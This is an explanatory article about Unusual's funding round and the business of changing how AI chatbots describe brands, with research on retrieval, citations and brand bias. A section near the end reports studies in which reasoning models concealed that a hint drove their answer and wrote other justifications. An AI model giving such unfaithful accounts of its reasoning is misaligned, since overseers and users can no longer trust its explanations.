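# Unusual's $3.6 million funding round and the business of changing what AI says about brands

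## What is Unusual, and what did its investors back?

Unusual is a San Francisco startup that companies pay to change how AI chatbots describe them. It asks the AI models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude hundreds of questions about a client, looks for patterns in the answers, and then writes and hosts web pages meant to change later answers. On January 5, 2026, the company announced that it had raised $3.6 million. The round is small for an AI business, but it is of interest for its premise that AI models hold something like opinions about brands, which an outside firm can discover and change.

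### What happens when a buyer asks a chatbot

"AI model" here means a large language model, a program that learned from a huge amount of text how to continue a piece of writing and can therefore answer questions in prose. *Meet the Model*, an article in the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge, gives the example of someone shopping for a coffee machine. That person used to type "best coffee machines" into a search engine, get a long list of links and compare the machines alone. Now they ask ChatGPT or Gemini for the best machine under $200 for someone who drinks two cups a day, and get a few recommendations.

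Those recommendations can come from model memory or web retrieval. Model memory is what the model learned in training and can repeat without looking anything up. If years of reviews complained that a brand's machines leak, the complaint may have become part of the model's memory, where it will stay until the developer trains a new version. In web retrieval, which many AI products use, the product searches the web before answering and gives the model pages to write from. The answer often links to those pages, and these links are called citations. If a manufacturer fixed its leak last month, shoppers might learn of it through web retrieval, but almost certainly not from the memory of a model whose training ended last year.

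Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the practice of changing online content so that AI answers mention, cite or favour it. Some practitioners prefer to call it answer engine optimization (AEO). Both names are modelled on search engine optimization (SEO), the older practice of getting pages to rank high on Google. SiliconANGLE's *Unusual raises $3.6M to shape how AI models talk about brands* (2026) describes the usual approach as writing concise, direct answers that Google's AI Overviews, ChatGPT and Perplexity can easily pick up. The natural measure of this work is the mention rate, the share of answers to a fixed set of questions that name the brand. If the coffee-machine maker appeared in ten out of a hundred answers before the work and thirty afterwards, a GEO firm would call that a success.

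### The round

The five investors were BoxGroup, Long Journey Ventures, Y Combinator, Phosphor Capital, and Max Mullen, a co-founder of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. According to Unusual's press release, preserved in MarTech Series' *Unusual Raises $3.6M Round*, the company planned to use the money to hire and to further develop its "AI optimization platform".

The company did not disclose a valuation, so nobody outside the deal knows what share of Unusual the $3.6 million bought. It did not name a lead investor either. StartupIntros, a database of startup deals, classes the round as a seed round and leaves the lead investor column blank. Many seed rounds have no lead, but the lead normally negotiates the price and studies the business most closely, so without one it is difficult to tell how carefully anyone did either here. Unusual also did not say how much each investor put in.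 Y Combinator, an accelerator that funds very young companies and coaches them for three months, puts $500,000 into each company it accepts, according to its *Press & Media* page. It is unclear whether the $3.6 million includes that standard investment.

Two of the named backers make many small investments. Y Combinator has funded more than 5,000 startups since 2005. Phosphor Capital (2025), which invests only in companies that have been through Y Combinator, announced at its launch that it had raised and invested $34 million and had 225 companies in its portfolio, an average of about $150,000 each. Such an investor needs only a few of its companies to succeed, so its decision to back a startup is modest evidence that it believes that startup's thesis.

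At least three of Unusual's five backers have also invested in Reducto, the customer that Unusual puts forward most often. Reducto sells AI software for reading documents. Phosphor Capital lists Reducto in its portfolio, and Reducto named Y Combinator and BoxGroup among its existing investors when it announced its own latest funding. Nothing suggests that Reducto's praise is insincere, but startups that share investors often buy from one another, so its testimonial is weaker evidence of demand than one from an unconnected customer would be.

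### From search ads to "AI Relations"

Will Jack, the chief executive, and Keller Maloney, the president, founded the company in 2024. Its legal name is Pacific Intelligence Works, Inc. (Chowdhry, 2026, *Unusual*). Jack had earlier founded Remedy Health, a healthcare startup backed by the venture firms Khosla and Greylock, and had worked at SpaceX, where, by the company's account, he built an early prototype of the Starlink satellite-internet system. According to Unusual's *Chief of Staff* job advert, he began applying black-box interpretability to an older type of language model at MIT in 2014, which means inferring why a model answers as it does from its inputs and outputs alone. Unusual now presents this technique as the core of its method, so this part of his biography matters to its sales pitch. Maloney studied econometrics at Princeton and ran growth at a startup named Gatsby. According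 to the same advert, he made 15,000 cold calls for the Biden campaign in Pennsylvania.

Before working on chatbots, the two founders went through Y Combinator's Fall 2024 batch with a product named Aditto, whose launch StartupIntros (2024) dates to November 13 of that year. Aditto wrote new search ads and landing pages every day based on what people were searching for, and it changed a client's website to suit each visitor. Someone who arrived from Y Combinator's site, for instance, saw a different version of the home page. The founders reported in Unusual's *Aditto* launch post that their first customer doubled its leads and halved its cost per conversion in the first week. A second offering promised conversions "up to 4x" higher from a client's ads, SEO articles and LinkedIn outreach. Extruct AI, a company-data service, still lists Unusual partly under website personalization, a holdover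 from this period.

Unusual launched its current product, "AI Relations", on September 23, 2025, according to StartupIntros (2025). The founders pitched it as public relations for AI models. Most sources put the company's founding in 2024, while AdExchanger's *This Startup Says Good Isn’t Good Enough*, an interview from January 2026, has the company launching in September 2025 with two people. Both dates are right, since the first refers to the company's founding and the second to the product's launch.

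The product had been public for about fifteen weeks when Unusual announced the round. The press release relies on a three-month project with Reducto, which must have begun by early October, either before the launch or within a couple of weeks of it. Investors had very little track record to judge. They were backing two founders, one with a research background, who had changed direction twice in a year and settled on a subject that marketers were anxious about.

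The company has since changed how it describes itself. An older version of its Y Combinator profile, *Unusual*, opens with an offer to "discover and change how AI models talk about your brand", while the current version opens with "Market to AI agents". AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks for users, in this case comparing and buying products. In its job adverts, the company says that AI models first gathered information, then gave advice, and are increasingly becoming buyers that "shop, evaluate, and transact on behalf of humans". The newer slogan rests more on a forecast than the older one did, since chatbots already talk about brands.

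### Search engines and influencers

Unusual's main argument is that its rivals misunderstand chatbots. Maloney told SiliconANGLE that others treat AI models as the next search engine, whereas "we're treating them a bit more like human influencers". Kulveer Taggar of Phosphor Capital gave the same reason for investing, praising the company for "treating models like key opinion leaders".

The difference affects what to measure, because a search engine either shows a company near the top of the page or doesn't, while an influencer can mention a company often and still harm it. According to Unusual, AI models rated Reducto's product highly but described it as niche software for startups, although Reducto sells to some of the largest companies in the world. Measuring the mention rate would not have revealed this problem, since Reducto was in the answers, but a purchasing manager at a bank who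 asked for an enterprise product might still have ruled it out. Jack also argues that a buyer now searches, researches, evaluates and selects within one conversation, so the wording of the answers matters throughout. Unusual calls the goal AI brand alignment, which means getting AI models to describe a brand the way the brand describes itself.

That definition relies on a brand's description of itself, which is advertising and may or may not be accurate. Reducto's description seems accurate, since the models were wrong if the company does serve giant enterprises, but another client's might not be.

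Unusual also differs less from its rivals than its slogan suggests. It sells GEO too, and its press release describes a platform that improves both AI visibility and AI brand alignment. Either comparison leads to largely the same remedy, which is to put more and better text where AI products will find it. The influencer comparison also has a weakness, because a human influencer's view persists from day to day, while a chatbot composes each answer afresh from model memory and whatever pages it has retrieved. Unusual replies in its *Founding Engineer* advert that its researchers find "remarkably stable beliefs" beneath the "surface noise".

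For the investment to pay off, something like that has to be true, and other conditions have to hold too. If a model's description of a brand changes randomly each time it is asked, Unusual's scores are noise. If the description is stable but new web pages don't change it, Unusual can sell surveys of what models say but not a way to change it. And if buyers give little weight to what chatbots tell them, a client could get everything it paid for and see no difference in sales.

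### "The first and only company"

The press release's claim that Unusual is "the first and only company to help brands change how AI talks ..." is false if taken literally. In August 2025, six weeks before "AI Relations" appeared, Fortune (2025) reported that Profound, a New York startup that helps brands appear in AI answers, already had hundreds of clients and also claimed to have been first in the field. Another company from Unusual's own accelerator, in the Summer 2025 batch, does much of the same work. According to Y Combinator's *The Prompting Company* profile, the founders find the questions that a client's customers ask AI models, check how often the product comes up, and then write and place content to improve the result. SiliconANGLE's article on the round noted that several startups were in the market, and the press release itself has a paragraph about Unusual's competitors.

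The claim is easier to defend in a narrower form, that other firms raise the number of mentions and only Unusual changes the substance of what a model writes. This is partly right about emphasis, since The Prompting Company's slogan is only about getting "mentioned in ChatGPT". But other firms were also working on substance. In Kleiner Perkins' *How Brands Stay Visible When AI Decides* (2025), a podcast page from one of Profound's investors that appeared two weeks before Unusual's announcement, Profound's chief executive discusses brand narrative and "leverage inside AI models".

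The marketing agency Seer Interactive is a closer parallel, since it used GEO on a misconception about itself. Over three months, the phrase "high account manager turnover" came up 67 times in AI answers about the agency. Its staff traced the phrase to a single five-year-old client review that several review sites had copied. Pages with that review were turning up for 38 percent of the brand questions the agency tracked, and the answers read as though many clients had complained. Seer used ordinary GEO tools to make the kind of diagnosis that Unusual sells. As for measurement, Everything-PR's *Evertune AI Brand Index* (2026) shows that another rival, Evertune, was scoring brands across eleven AI models by August 2026.

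Unusual centred its pitch on how AI portrays a brand, when many competitors led with visibility. That is a respectable position, but a much smaller claim than "first and only". Maloney himself gave the best argument against that phrase when he told AdExchanger that chatbots flag a company's claim to be "the best" or "the only" provider of something as marketing talk and discount it.

### The company since January 2026

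In the press release, Unusual named Reducto, the budgeting app Monarch Money, the public relations firm Axia PR, and Popl as customers, and said it had "dozens more". An earlier customer was Parley, which sells AI to law firms. Unusual's current Y Combinator profile mentions the petition site Change.org, the software company Astronomer, and unnamed Fortune 100 brands, and its job adverts add "Big Five" marketing agencies. If these descriptions are accurate, its customers have shifted from fellow startups towards large corporations, though Unusual does not name the largest ones.

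Staff numbers have grown more slowly, from two people in Y Combinator's older profile to four in the current one. One of the additions is Sarah Xu, who heads sales and marketing and previously worked at Google and at the healthcare company Ambience. The company says its team is very small and relies heavily on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In its *Founding GTM Lead* advert, for a sales position, Unusual says it has grown "with essentially one person running marketing and sales part-time", and that about 13 percent of the people it contacted in one recent campaign replied. That is a high rate for unsolicited sales messages and a sign that marketers are curious, but it doesn't show how many of them bought.

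The adverts also point to a change in what the company sells. Unusual's *AI Strategist* position is essentially a consultant's job. The successful applicant would manage a portfolio of clients, meet their chief executives, and turn the company's analyses into decisions about content and positioning. Expanding this work requires more staff in a way that selling software does not. Extruct AI reports a list price starting at $3,499 a month, or about $42,000 a year. At that rate, two dozen clients would bring in about $1 million annually, but the prices clients actually pay are not public.

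The chief of staff advert lists preparing materials for "our next fundraising round" among the job's duties, which implies that Unusual had not closed another round when it posted the job. Its larger rival, Profound, raised $180 million in September 2026, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's MarTech, AI & CX News* (2026). That is fifty times the size of Unusual's round. Unusual gives no revenue or customer-retention figures in its profile or adverts, but it promises candidates for the strategist job a walkthrough of current customers and "impact generated" once they have signed a non-disclosure agreement.

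## Where does an AI model's description of a brand come from?

Anyone who wants to change a chatbot's description of a brand has to know whether the description came from the model's memory or from retrieved pages. A company can correct its own web page in an afternoon, but it cannot edit a model's memory.

### From question to answer

Engines (AI products that can search the web and write an answer) differ a great deal in how often they search before answering a question such as "Which home internet provider is the most reliable?" Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (*The Popular Get More Popular*, 2026) put shopping questions to three engines with web search switched on. Perplexity searched every time and GPT-5.5 searched 98 percent of the time, but Gemini 3.6 Flash searched only 44 percent of the time.

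If the model searches, it writes its own queries. For *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) collected daily answers to 651 questions about American home internet for 90 days, then sent the questions again through a developer interface that returns ChatGPT's queries and the pages it retrieved. ChatGPT turned each question into about four short queries and kept fewer than half of the user's words. It added the current year to 23 percent of the queries and a brand the user had not named to 28 percent. A question about reliability might become a search for Verizon outages in 2026.

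The search returns a ranked list of pages. ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three, mostly from the top of the list. It cited 44 percent of the pages in first place and 3.5 percent of those between eleventh and twentieth. It cited only pages that its own search had found. Ranking high on Google helped little, because 97 percent of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 results for the same queries, although about half of those pages came from websites that did appear there.

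Google's AI summaries and its ordinary search results mostly use different sources. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that across 11,500 queries, AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's results, shared only 18 percent of their sources with the ordinary results below them. For shopping keywords the figure was 8 percent. AI Overviews also drew less on websites that block Google's AI crawler, so a company that blocks it to protect its content may become harder to find.

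Finally, the model reads the pages and writes the answer, and its memory again affects the result. Chen and Koudas gave models a question and five product profiles, with the brand names either shown or hidden. ChatGPT put Spectrum, a cable company, in its top three 33 percentage points less often when the name was shown, and Google Fiber 12 points more often. The facts in the profiles were the same, so the difference came from what the model had learned about the names.

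These results come from small, cheap models (GPT-5.4 nano for ChatGPT), and the larger ones in consumer apps may behave differently. Chen and Koudas also wrote their questions for organisations that use their monitoring platform, rather than taking them from records of real users' questions.

### Where brands drop out

In *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Unusual's own researchers (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) studied where brands get left out of AI recommendations. They put 215 buying questions to OpenAI and Anthropic models, in about 37,000 runs. For each of 533 brands, from category leaders such as Salesforce to regional firms, they recorded whether the search found it, whether the answer mentioned it and whether the answer recommended it.

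In the set-up that the researchers consider closest to a premium shopping product, the search turned up category leaders for 77 percent of the relevant questions, mid-sized brands for 23 percent and regional firms for 3 percent. About half of the specialist and regional firms did not come up in any run. When the category leaders came up, the models recommended them only 25 to 41 percent of the time.

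Unusual has a commercial interest in this account because it sells help with every one of these stages. The specialist firms came largely from recent Y Combinator batches, so many of the invisible ones were probably very young startups that few people had written about. A category leader may also go unrecommended because another product suits the question better, which is not a failure to fix. Jack and colleagues concede that their records show where a brand dropped out but not why. The selection does also occur outside American products. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) compares the brands in 4,493 answers with the brands on the pages those answers cited, and reports that many brands on the pages are missing from the answers.

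Even when a brand appears in an answer, its description can be wrong or out of date. Web search doesn't always prevent this, because the retrieved pages may be old. *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the dates of pages that AI search engines cited. In answers about consumer electronics, the median cited page was two to three months old, compared with more than four months for Google's results. For cars, it was five to seven months old, compared with sixteen for Google's. If a carmaker cut its prices last month, most of the cited pages would therefore predate the cut.

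Web search also makes the wording more confident. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-4o mini 11,000 general questions and found that it used tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" 40 percent less often with web search than without. If the same is true of questions about brands, an answer based on one complaint in an old review may give the reader little indication of how weak the evidence is.

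### Why famous brands appear more often

Monaco and colleagues measured how much fame helps a brand in AI answers. They used 80 shopping questions based on Italians' Google searches, such as which motorbike insurance to choose. The questions covered insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty, and none named a brand. They asked each question in four versions, once on its own and once after each of three short descriptions of the buyer. GPT-5.5, Gemini and Perplexity each answered every version ten times with web search and ten times without, which made 19,200 answers. The researchers measured popularity by the number of Google searches for a brand's name in Italy.

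The sample was the 1,176 brands that at least one engine had mentioned five times or more. The engines mentioned and cited the most popular fifth of these brands 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. Because so many brands compete for a place, even a typical brand in the top fifth appeared in only 1.2 to 5.3 percent of answers, depending on the engine. A typical brand in the bottom fifth appeared in less than 1 percent. Popular brands got more mentions in 23 of the 24 combinations of engine, sector and search setting. The pattern was less consistent for citations, where it was significant in only 8 of 12 combinations.

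The true gap between famous and obscure brands is probably wider, because the sample leaves out brands that the engines hardly ever mentioned. But some of the advantage may be deserved. Popular brands may be popular because they are good or easy to buy, and the researchers had no independent ranking of the products to compare with the answers.

Web search did not reduce the advantage of famous brands, even though it lets a model find companies that are not in its memory. A brand that Italians searched for ten times as often as another appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred when the models couldn't search the web and 0.89 more when they could. The models may still have used what they retrieved. The web also has more pages about famous brands, so a model that relied entirely on web pages might show much the same bias. Answers to the same question also tended to name similar brands when they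 came from similar search queries, which is hard to explain if the brands came only from memory.

Memory does steer the search, though. GPT-5.5's developer interface lists the model's searches in order, and the model writes its first query before it has retrieved anything, so any brand in that query must have come from memory. Among the travel brands that ended up in its answers, 45 percent of the most popular fifth were already in the first search, compared with 7 percent of the least popular. In insurance, the share rose with popularity only from 1 to 8 percent, and the paper reports no such rise for the other two sectors. Chen and Koudas found a similar effect for home internet. ChatGPT put a brand into its queries 67 percent of the time if the model would have recommended that brand without searching, and 11 percent otherwise.

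A famous brand can therefore get into an answer because the model searches for it by name and cites the pages it finds. The reader naturally assumes that those pages were the reason for the recommendation.

Little-known companies depend much more on the search. Chen and Koudas also followed 55 questions about a niche kind of business software, where the model behind ChatGPT had hardly any of the vendors in its memory. If an answer cited a third-party page that named a vendor, the odds that the answer also named that vendor were about 40 times higher, compared with about four times higher for home internet providers. New web pages should therefore do most for companies that models have learned little about. Unusual's customer list, however, has been shifting towards large corporations, about which models have already learned a great deal.

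The share of brands that comes from memory alone is harder to estimate, because researchers have checked different things. Chen and Koudas found that in 46 percent of cases where ChatGPT mentioned a brand the user had not named, no page it cited named the brand either. In *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026), Unusual's researchers Jack, Lehman and colleagues looked for recommended brands in the models' queries and in the titles, addresses and short extracts that the search returned. They found no trace of the brand for 43 to 52 percent of the recommendations by Anthropic's models and 8 to 29 percent of those by OpenAI's. They did not record full pages, so a brand named only in the rest of a page would look as if it had come from memory. Monaco and colleagues checked full pages and found the brand's name in at least one source for 95.5 percent of GPT-5.5's mentions and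 61 percent of Gemini's. They could not verify another 25 percent of Gemini's mentions.

Model size may explain much of this spread. In Unusual's data, the share with no trace was 21 to 29 percent for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini and 8 to 12 percent for the full GPT-5.4, and Chen and Koudas tested an even smaller model. People who use OpenAI's best models probably get answers that rest more on the web than the 46 percent figure suggests. But finding a brand on a retrieved page doesn't show that the model got it from there, since the model may have searched for that brand by name.

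### What a buyer's profile changes

The Italian study's buyer profiles were three sentences long and covered the person's stage of life, experience with the product and attitude to price. They were the only thing in the study that weakened popular brands' advantage. Without a profile, a brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in 0.98 more answers per hundred. When the profile described a buyer who wanted to spend as little as possible, the difference fell to 0.80. Changing that buyer's attitude to price gave 0.85, and changing the stage of life or experience gave 0.89, which was not significantly different from having no profile.

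One likely reason is that the profile changed what the engines searched for. When the profile described a thrifty buyer, GPT-5.5 and the other engines put a price word into at least one query in 86 to 96 percent of cases for travel, sport and fashion, compared with 25 to 46 percent without a profile. They then retrieved different pages, which probably made them more likely to consider lesser-known brands. However, only 12 of the 36 comparisons by engine, sector and profile showed a significant change, and in 11 of those the profile reduced the advantage.

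Unusual's paper *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026), by Jack, Lehman and colleagues, compares the brands AI recommends when the same questions are asked on behalf of ten different buyers, from a solo founder to a procurement executive. Up to 75 percent of the recommended mid-market brands changed from one buyer to another, compared with 20 to 29 percent of category leaders. But the 75 percent includes changes that occur even when the same question is repeated for the same buyer. Across all brands, two batches of answers had 42 to 51 percent of their recommendations in common when the buyer was the same, and 22 to 35 percent when the buyers were different. The buyer's profile therefore accounts for a substantial drop in overlap, of 12 to 20 percentage points.

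### Which websites the engines rely on

The best-known finding about sources comes from *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025), by Chen, Wang and colleagues. They gave Google and a version of GPT-4o with web search 1,000 requests such as "Rank the best smartphones from 1 to 10". They sorted the websites each returned into companies' own sites, social platforms and "earned" media, meaning independent news, review and comparison sites. For electronics in the United States, 92 percent of GPT-4o's sources were earned media, compared with about half of Google's. For cars the figures were 82 and 45 percent, and for software 73 and 45 percent. GPT-4o used almost no social media. The obvious lesson for marketers was to put less effort into their own websites and more into getting reviewers to write about their brands.

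Work from 2026 confirms this only for some questions and engines. *Navigating the Shift*, by the same researchers, tested 300 electronics questions of different kinds. When the user was comparing products, for example by asking for the best headphones under $200, earned media again supplied most of the sources (59 to 86 percent). When the user was ready to buy a particular product, companies' own sites supplied 52 to 68 percent. Much of the 2025 result therefore probably came from asking for rankings, which review sites publish.

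The engines also favor different sources. In Chen and Koudas's data on home internet, 64 percent of ChatGPT's citations went to the providers' own websites, while 83 percent of Gemini's went to third parties. The near absence of social media seems mostly specific to ChatGPT. In Huang and colleagues' study, GPT-4o mini took only 0.1 percent of its citations from social platforms, but Reddit alone accounted for 13 percent of Gemini's citations about home internet. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites figures from the marketing agency Tinuiti in which social sources made up 31 percent of Perplexity's citations and about 7 percent of ChatGPT's. Citations may understate the influence of forums, since Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT often consulted Reddit threads but rarely cited them.

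Third-party sources are not always independent, either. In *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026), only 2.9 percent of citations went to the website of the brand in question, which seems to support the 2025 finding, but 75.2 percent went to other companies in the same market, including competitors. Technology and business media received just 3.8 percent. A brand in that position should be more concerned about its rivals' product pages and blogs than about press coverage.

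*Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (Żatuchin, 2026) has a main dataset of about 131,500 citations from answers about 66 brands, mostly Nordic, Baltic and Central European, in 12 languages. Websites associated with the brands received 17.6 percent of the citations. Żatuchin also warns against treating the other 82.4 percent as earned media, because his categories do not establish who owns each site. The citations were spread over many websites. Wikipedia was the most cited in 11 of the 12 languages, but never with more than 5.7 percent of the citations.

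Companies that sell marketing services can find a figure to support almost any product. Yext, which sells software for managing business listings, reported that 86 percent of citations in AI answers went to sources that brands manage. Such figures depend heavily on the questions asked, the engine used and what counts as a source, so a client should ask for a count based on its own customers' questions.

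### How often are the answers wrong?

After AI answers described the marketing agency Seer Interactive as having high staff turnover, the agency checked how accurately AI platforms answered other questions about it. For *AI Declined to Answer Prompts About Our Brand 31% of the Time* (2026), it tracked 1,562 prompts about itself on six platforms from May 1 to June 9, 2026, and scored 28,123 responses. On average, 66 percent were accurate, 2.8 percent were inaccurate and 31.2 percent did not answer the prompt. When the platforms did answer, they were right 95.9 percent of the time.

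Seer was both the subject and the judge of the study. But it sells help with this problem, which gave it a commercial reason to find errors, so the low error rate is more believable than a high one would have been. More importantly, other companies may not do as well, because Seer has invested heavily in GEO and its own website supplied 35 percent of all the citations. A company with a thin website, or one that shares its name with another business, could easily get worse results. The scoring was also lenient, since a longer reply counted as accurate if it got the fact in question right.

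Three kinds of error made up roughly half of all the inaccurate answers. Answers placed Seer in a San Diego office it had closed (223 times), credited it with services it does not offer (109 times) and gave the wrong number of employees (85 times). Seer traces the errors to outdated model memory, old pages that the engines retrieved, and misreadings of its website.

Omissions were far more common than errors. Seer classified 80 percent of responses to questions comparing agencies as "no answer." This category seems to include answers that left Seer out as well as refusals, because Seer's example is a request for marketing agencies in Philadelphia, its home city, that produced a long list without Seer. Claude had the lowest error rate, at 1.1 percent, partly because it gave no answer 46 percent of the time and often suggested checking Seer's website.

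No independent researcher appears to have published an error rate for facts about brands. The closest figure comes from a 2023 audit of four AI search engines, cited by Huang and colleagues, which found that only 51.5 percent of the engines' statements were fully supported by the sources they cited. Those products are now several generations old, and a statement without full support may still be true. For shopping recommendations, Monaco and colleagues looked through the answers they had collected by hand and found no unfavourable mentions of a brand. A company that does badly in such answers is therefore much more likely to be missing from them than to be criticised.

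## Can anyone measure what an AI model thinks of a brand?

Seer Interactive could mark AI answers about itself right or wrong because it knew which offices it had closed. No record can show whether a judgment such as "niche software for startups" is correct, so a company can only find out how often AI models give it, and in response to which prompts. Unusual does this by surveying AI models, much as market researchers survey customers.

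### How the survey works

The client first chooses how it wants to be seen. In AdExchanger's example, a technology company wants buyers to think of it as a supplier to enterprises, not just to small startups. Unusual then sends a series of related questions to leading chatbots from several developers, and it updates its tools when new models come out. One question, quoted in the funding announcement in MarTech Series, is "in your mind, is [brand] a better solution for startups or enterprises?" Unusual said in that announcement that it asks hundreds of questions, but its older Y Combinator profile gave the number as "thousands."

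Software then looks for patterns in the answers. Unusual also examines the web pages that the models drew on and tries to work out their reasoning. AdExchanger calls this last step "surmising", a fair description because nobody outside the developer can watch the process. The survey produces a score out of 100 for an attribute (Reducto started at 18 for "enterprise readiness") and a list of "knowledge gaps", which are facts the models seem to lack and new pages could supply.

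Unusual has not published how it calculates the score. A score of 18 could mean that 18 percent of the answers chose "enterprises". It could also be the average of ratings the models gave on a scale of 0 to 100, or a grade from another AI model that read all the answers. If the score is a share of answers, a rise of 30 points means that almost a third of the answers switched to "enterprises". If it is an average rating, every answer may have become a little more favorable without any recommending the product to a large company.

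Unusual also doesn't publish the full list of questions, how often it repeats each one, whether the models can search the web, how much weight each model gets, or the margin of error. A reputable pollster would normally publish most of this. Clients may receive these details privately, but without them an outsider can't tell whether a score of 18 is really different from a score of 25.

### What "thinks" can mean

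A model "thinks" a product is for startups, in a modest sense, if its answers lean that way across many conversations and wordings, including ones where the user never brought up company size. Using the word this way doesn't require believing that ChatGPT has a mind. A survey can measure this tendency in the model's behaviour, provided the questions don't create it.

The question about startups and enterprises may well create the opinion it is meant to measure. It offers two choices, which pressures a model to pick one even if it knows almost nothing about the brand. In Seer Interactive's study, AI platforms often failed to answer the question, and a forced choice hides such ignorance. A model that has barely come across a company might reasonably guess "startups", because companies with little written about them tend to be young and small. The survey would then record a poor opinion where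 there was none, and the client would try to change that opinion when it only needed to supply a fact.

The order of the options can also affect the answer. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (Żatuchin, 2026) cites two studies in which AI systems changed their preferred item when researchers listed the same candidates in a different order. Unusual could easily guard against this by swapping the options in half of the questions and allowing "I don't know" as an answer. It could also ask about a made-up company. If that company also scores 18, the client's 18 doesn't measure what the model thinks of the client.

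*Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Malthouse, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how much a model's apparent opinion of a brand depends on the question. The researchers asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with web search turned off, to recommend up to five brands. When the request was simply for a hiking jacket, none of the 240 lists included L.L.Bean, a large American outdoor retailer. When the requests described shoppers with particular needs, such as a teacher who wanted something tough and affordable for school trips, L.L.Bean appeared in 5.4 percent of the lists. When the requests used the language of L.L.Bean's own marketing, it appeared in 88.5 percent. The corresponding figures for Craftsman drills were 0, 35.4 and 81.3 percent.

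The models have evidently learned what L.L.Bean stands for, but they almost never use that information when an ordinary shopper asks about hiking jackets. Malthouse and colleagues call the marketing-style requests "probes" because real shoppers would be unlikely to write them. If a brand appears only in replies to probes, the researchers conclude that the models have learned about it but don't bring it up in reply to ordinary requests. They tested only two brands this way and picked both because the models had left them out, so the gap between probes and ordinary requests is probably smaller for most brands.

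Unusual's sample question is even further from ordinary shopping, because it names the brand and only a buyer who had already heard of the company would ask it. The enterprise-readiness score could therefore rise a lot while the brand is still missing from the answers buyers get when they ask for a recommendation. This matters less for a client that already appears in most answers, as Reducto apparently did.

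Chatbots also differ in how opinionated they sound. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews 117 shopping questions from logs of real chatbot conversations, three times each. ChatGPT expressed a first-person preference, such as "my pick would be", in 79 percent of the answers that recommended a product, compared with 7 percent for Gemini and 2 percent for AI Overviews. This is probably because OpenAI gave ChatGPT a chattier manner, not because ChatGPT holds more opinions. Anyone who judged a model's enthusiasm from its wording would mistake that manner for a better view of the brand. The enthusiasm also varied between answers to the same question. For 27 to 40 percent of the questions, depending on the chatbot, it called something "the best" in only some of its three answers.

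### Asking a model for its reasons

Unusual also promises to explain the opinions it finds. In its current Y Combinator profile, the company says that black-box interpretability lets it see "the *why* behind each opinion", and Jack has argued that models reveal their reasoning. Researchers without access to a model's insides have two main ways to look for a reason. One is to change a single thing in the input and see whether the answer changes. Chen and Koudas did this by hiding the brand names. The rankings changed, which showed that the names affected them, whatever explanation the model might have offered.

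The other way is to ask the model to explain its answer, which is quicker but much less reliable. SparkToro, an audience-research company, has criticised marketers who do this and believe they have learned how the model works. It objects that a language model has no log of its inner workings to draw on. When asked for a reason, the model generates a plausible one the same way it generates any other text.

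Even the explanation that a model writes before it answers can leave out what drove the answer. Many current models work through a problem in text first, and some products display part of this text. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor believed the answer was A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was almost certainly the cause, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. In the remaining cases, the written reasoning justified the answer on other grounds.

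Later in 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a similar experiment with hints that took work to use, and the displayed reasoning nearly always showed the model using them. This is consistent with Anthropic's result, because a model that has to work something out in text shows its steps, while a simple hint can influence the answer without appearing in the text. Choosing between "startups" and "enterprises" takes little working out, so brand questions look more like Anthropic's case than METR's. A model could favour a supplier because its name is familiar, then give a plausible justification based on security certificates. The models in both experiments are old, and newer ones may disclose their reasons more reliably, but a firm that sells explanations should show that they do.

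Marketers may be reading a summary of a model's reasoning rather than the original. Seer Interactive's *Use Reasoning Models to Research Why You Aren't Visible in AI Search* recounts that when OpenAI released its o1 models in 2024, it hid their raw reasoning and displayed a summary written by a model. Seer turned to DeepSeek R1, which did show its reasoning, but most customers use a different model.

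Citations have a similar problem. ChatGPT cites only a few of the pages it retrieves, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues stress that neither the citations nor the full list of retrieved pages shows which ones shaped the answer. The citations also changed between answers. In their study, one ChatGPT answer displayed an average of 2.65 different websites, and three answers to the same question displayed an average of 5.56 in total. A consultant who checks the sources of a single answer will therefore miss many of the sites that customers see.

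A model's explanations can still suggest what to test. If an explanation cites an old review as the reason for a doubtful answer about a supplier, the consultant can give the model the same set of pages with and without that review and compare the answers. A distinctive phrase is also good evidence of a claim's source, and Seer used one to trace its supposed staff turnover to a single review without relying on a model's explanation. It is not publicly known whether Unusual runs such tests for its clients. "Black-box interpretability" is a fair description of its work if it does, but overstates it if the company mostly reads explanations and citations.

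### The same question, a different answer

Even a perfect question is of little use if the answer changes every time. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* gives the main results of the best-known study of this, published in January 2026. Rand Fishkin, a co-founder of SparkToro, and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai, a startup that sells AI tracking, had volunteers run 12 prompts a total of 2,961 times on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search. The prompts asked for recommendations of things such as chef's knives, cancer hospitals and science fiction novels. ChatGPT and Google each returned the same list of brands less than once in 100 tries, and the same list in the same order less than once in 1,000.

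The mention rates were much steadier than the lists, so measuring AI opinions may still be possible. The researchers asked 142 people to write their own prompts about headphones for a relative who travels. The prompts shared almost no wording, yet Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple each appeared in 55 to 77 percent of the 994 answers.

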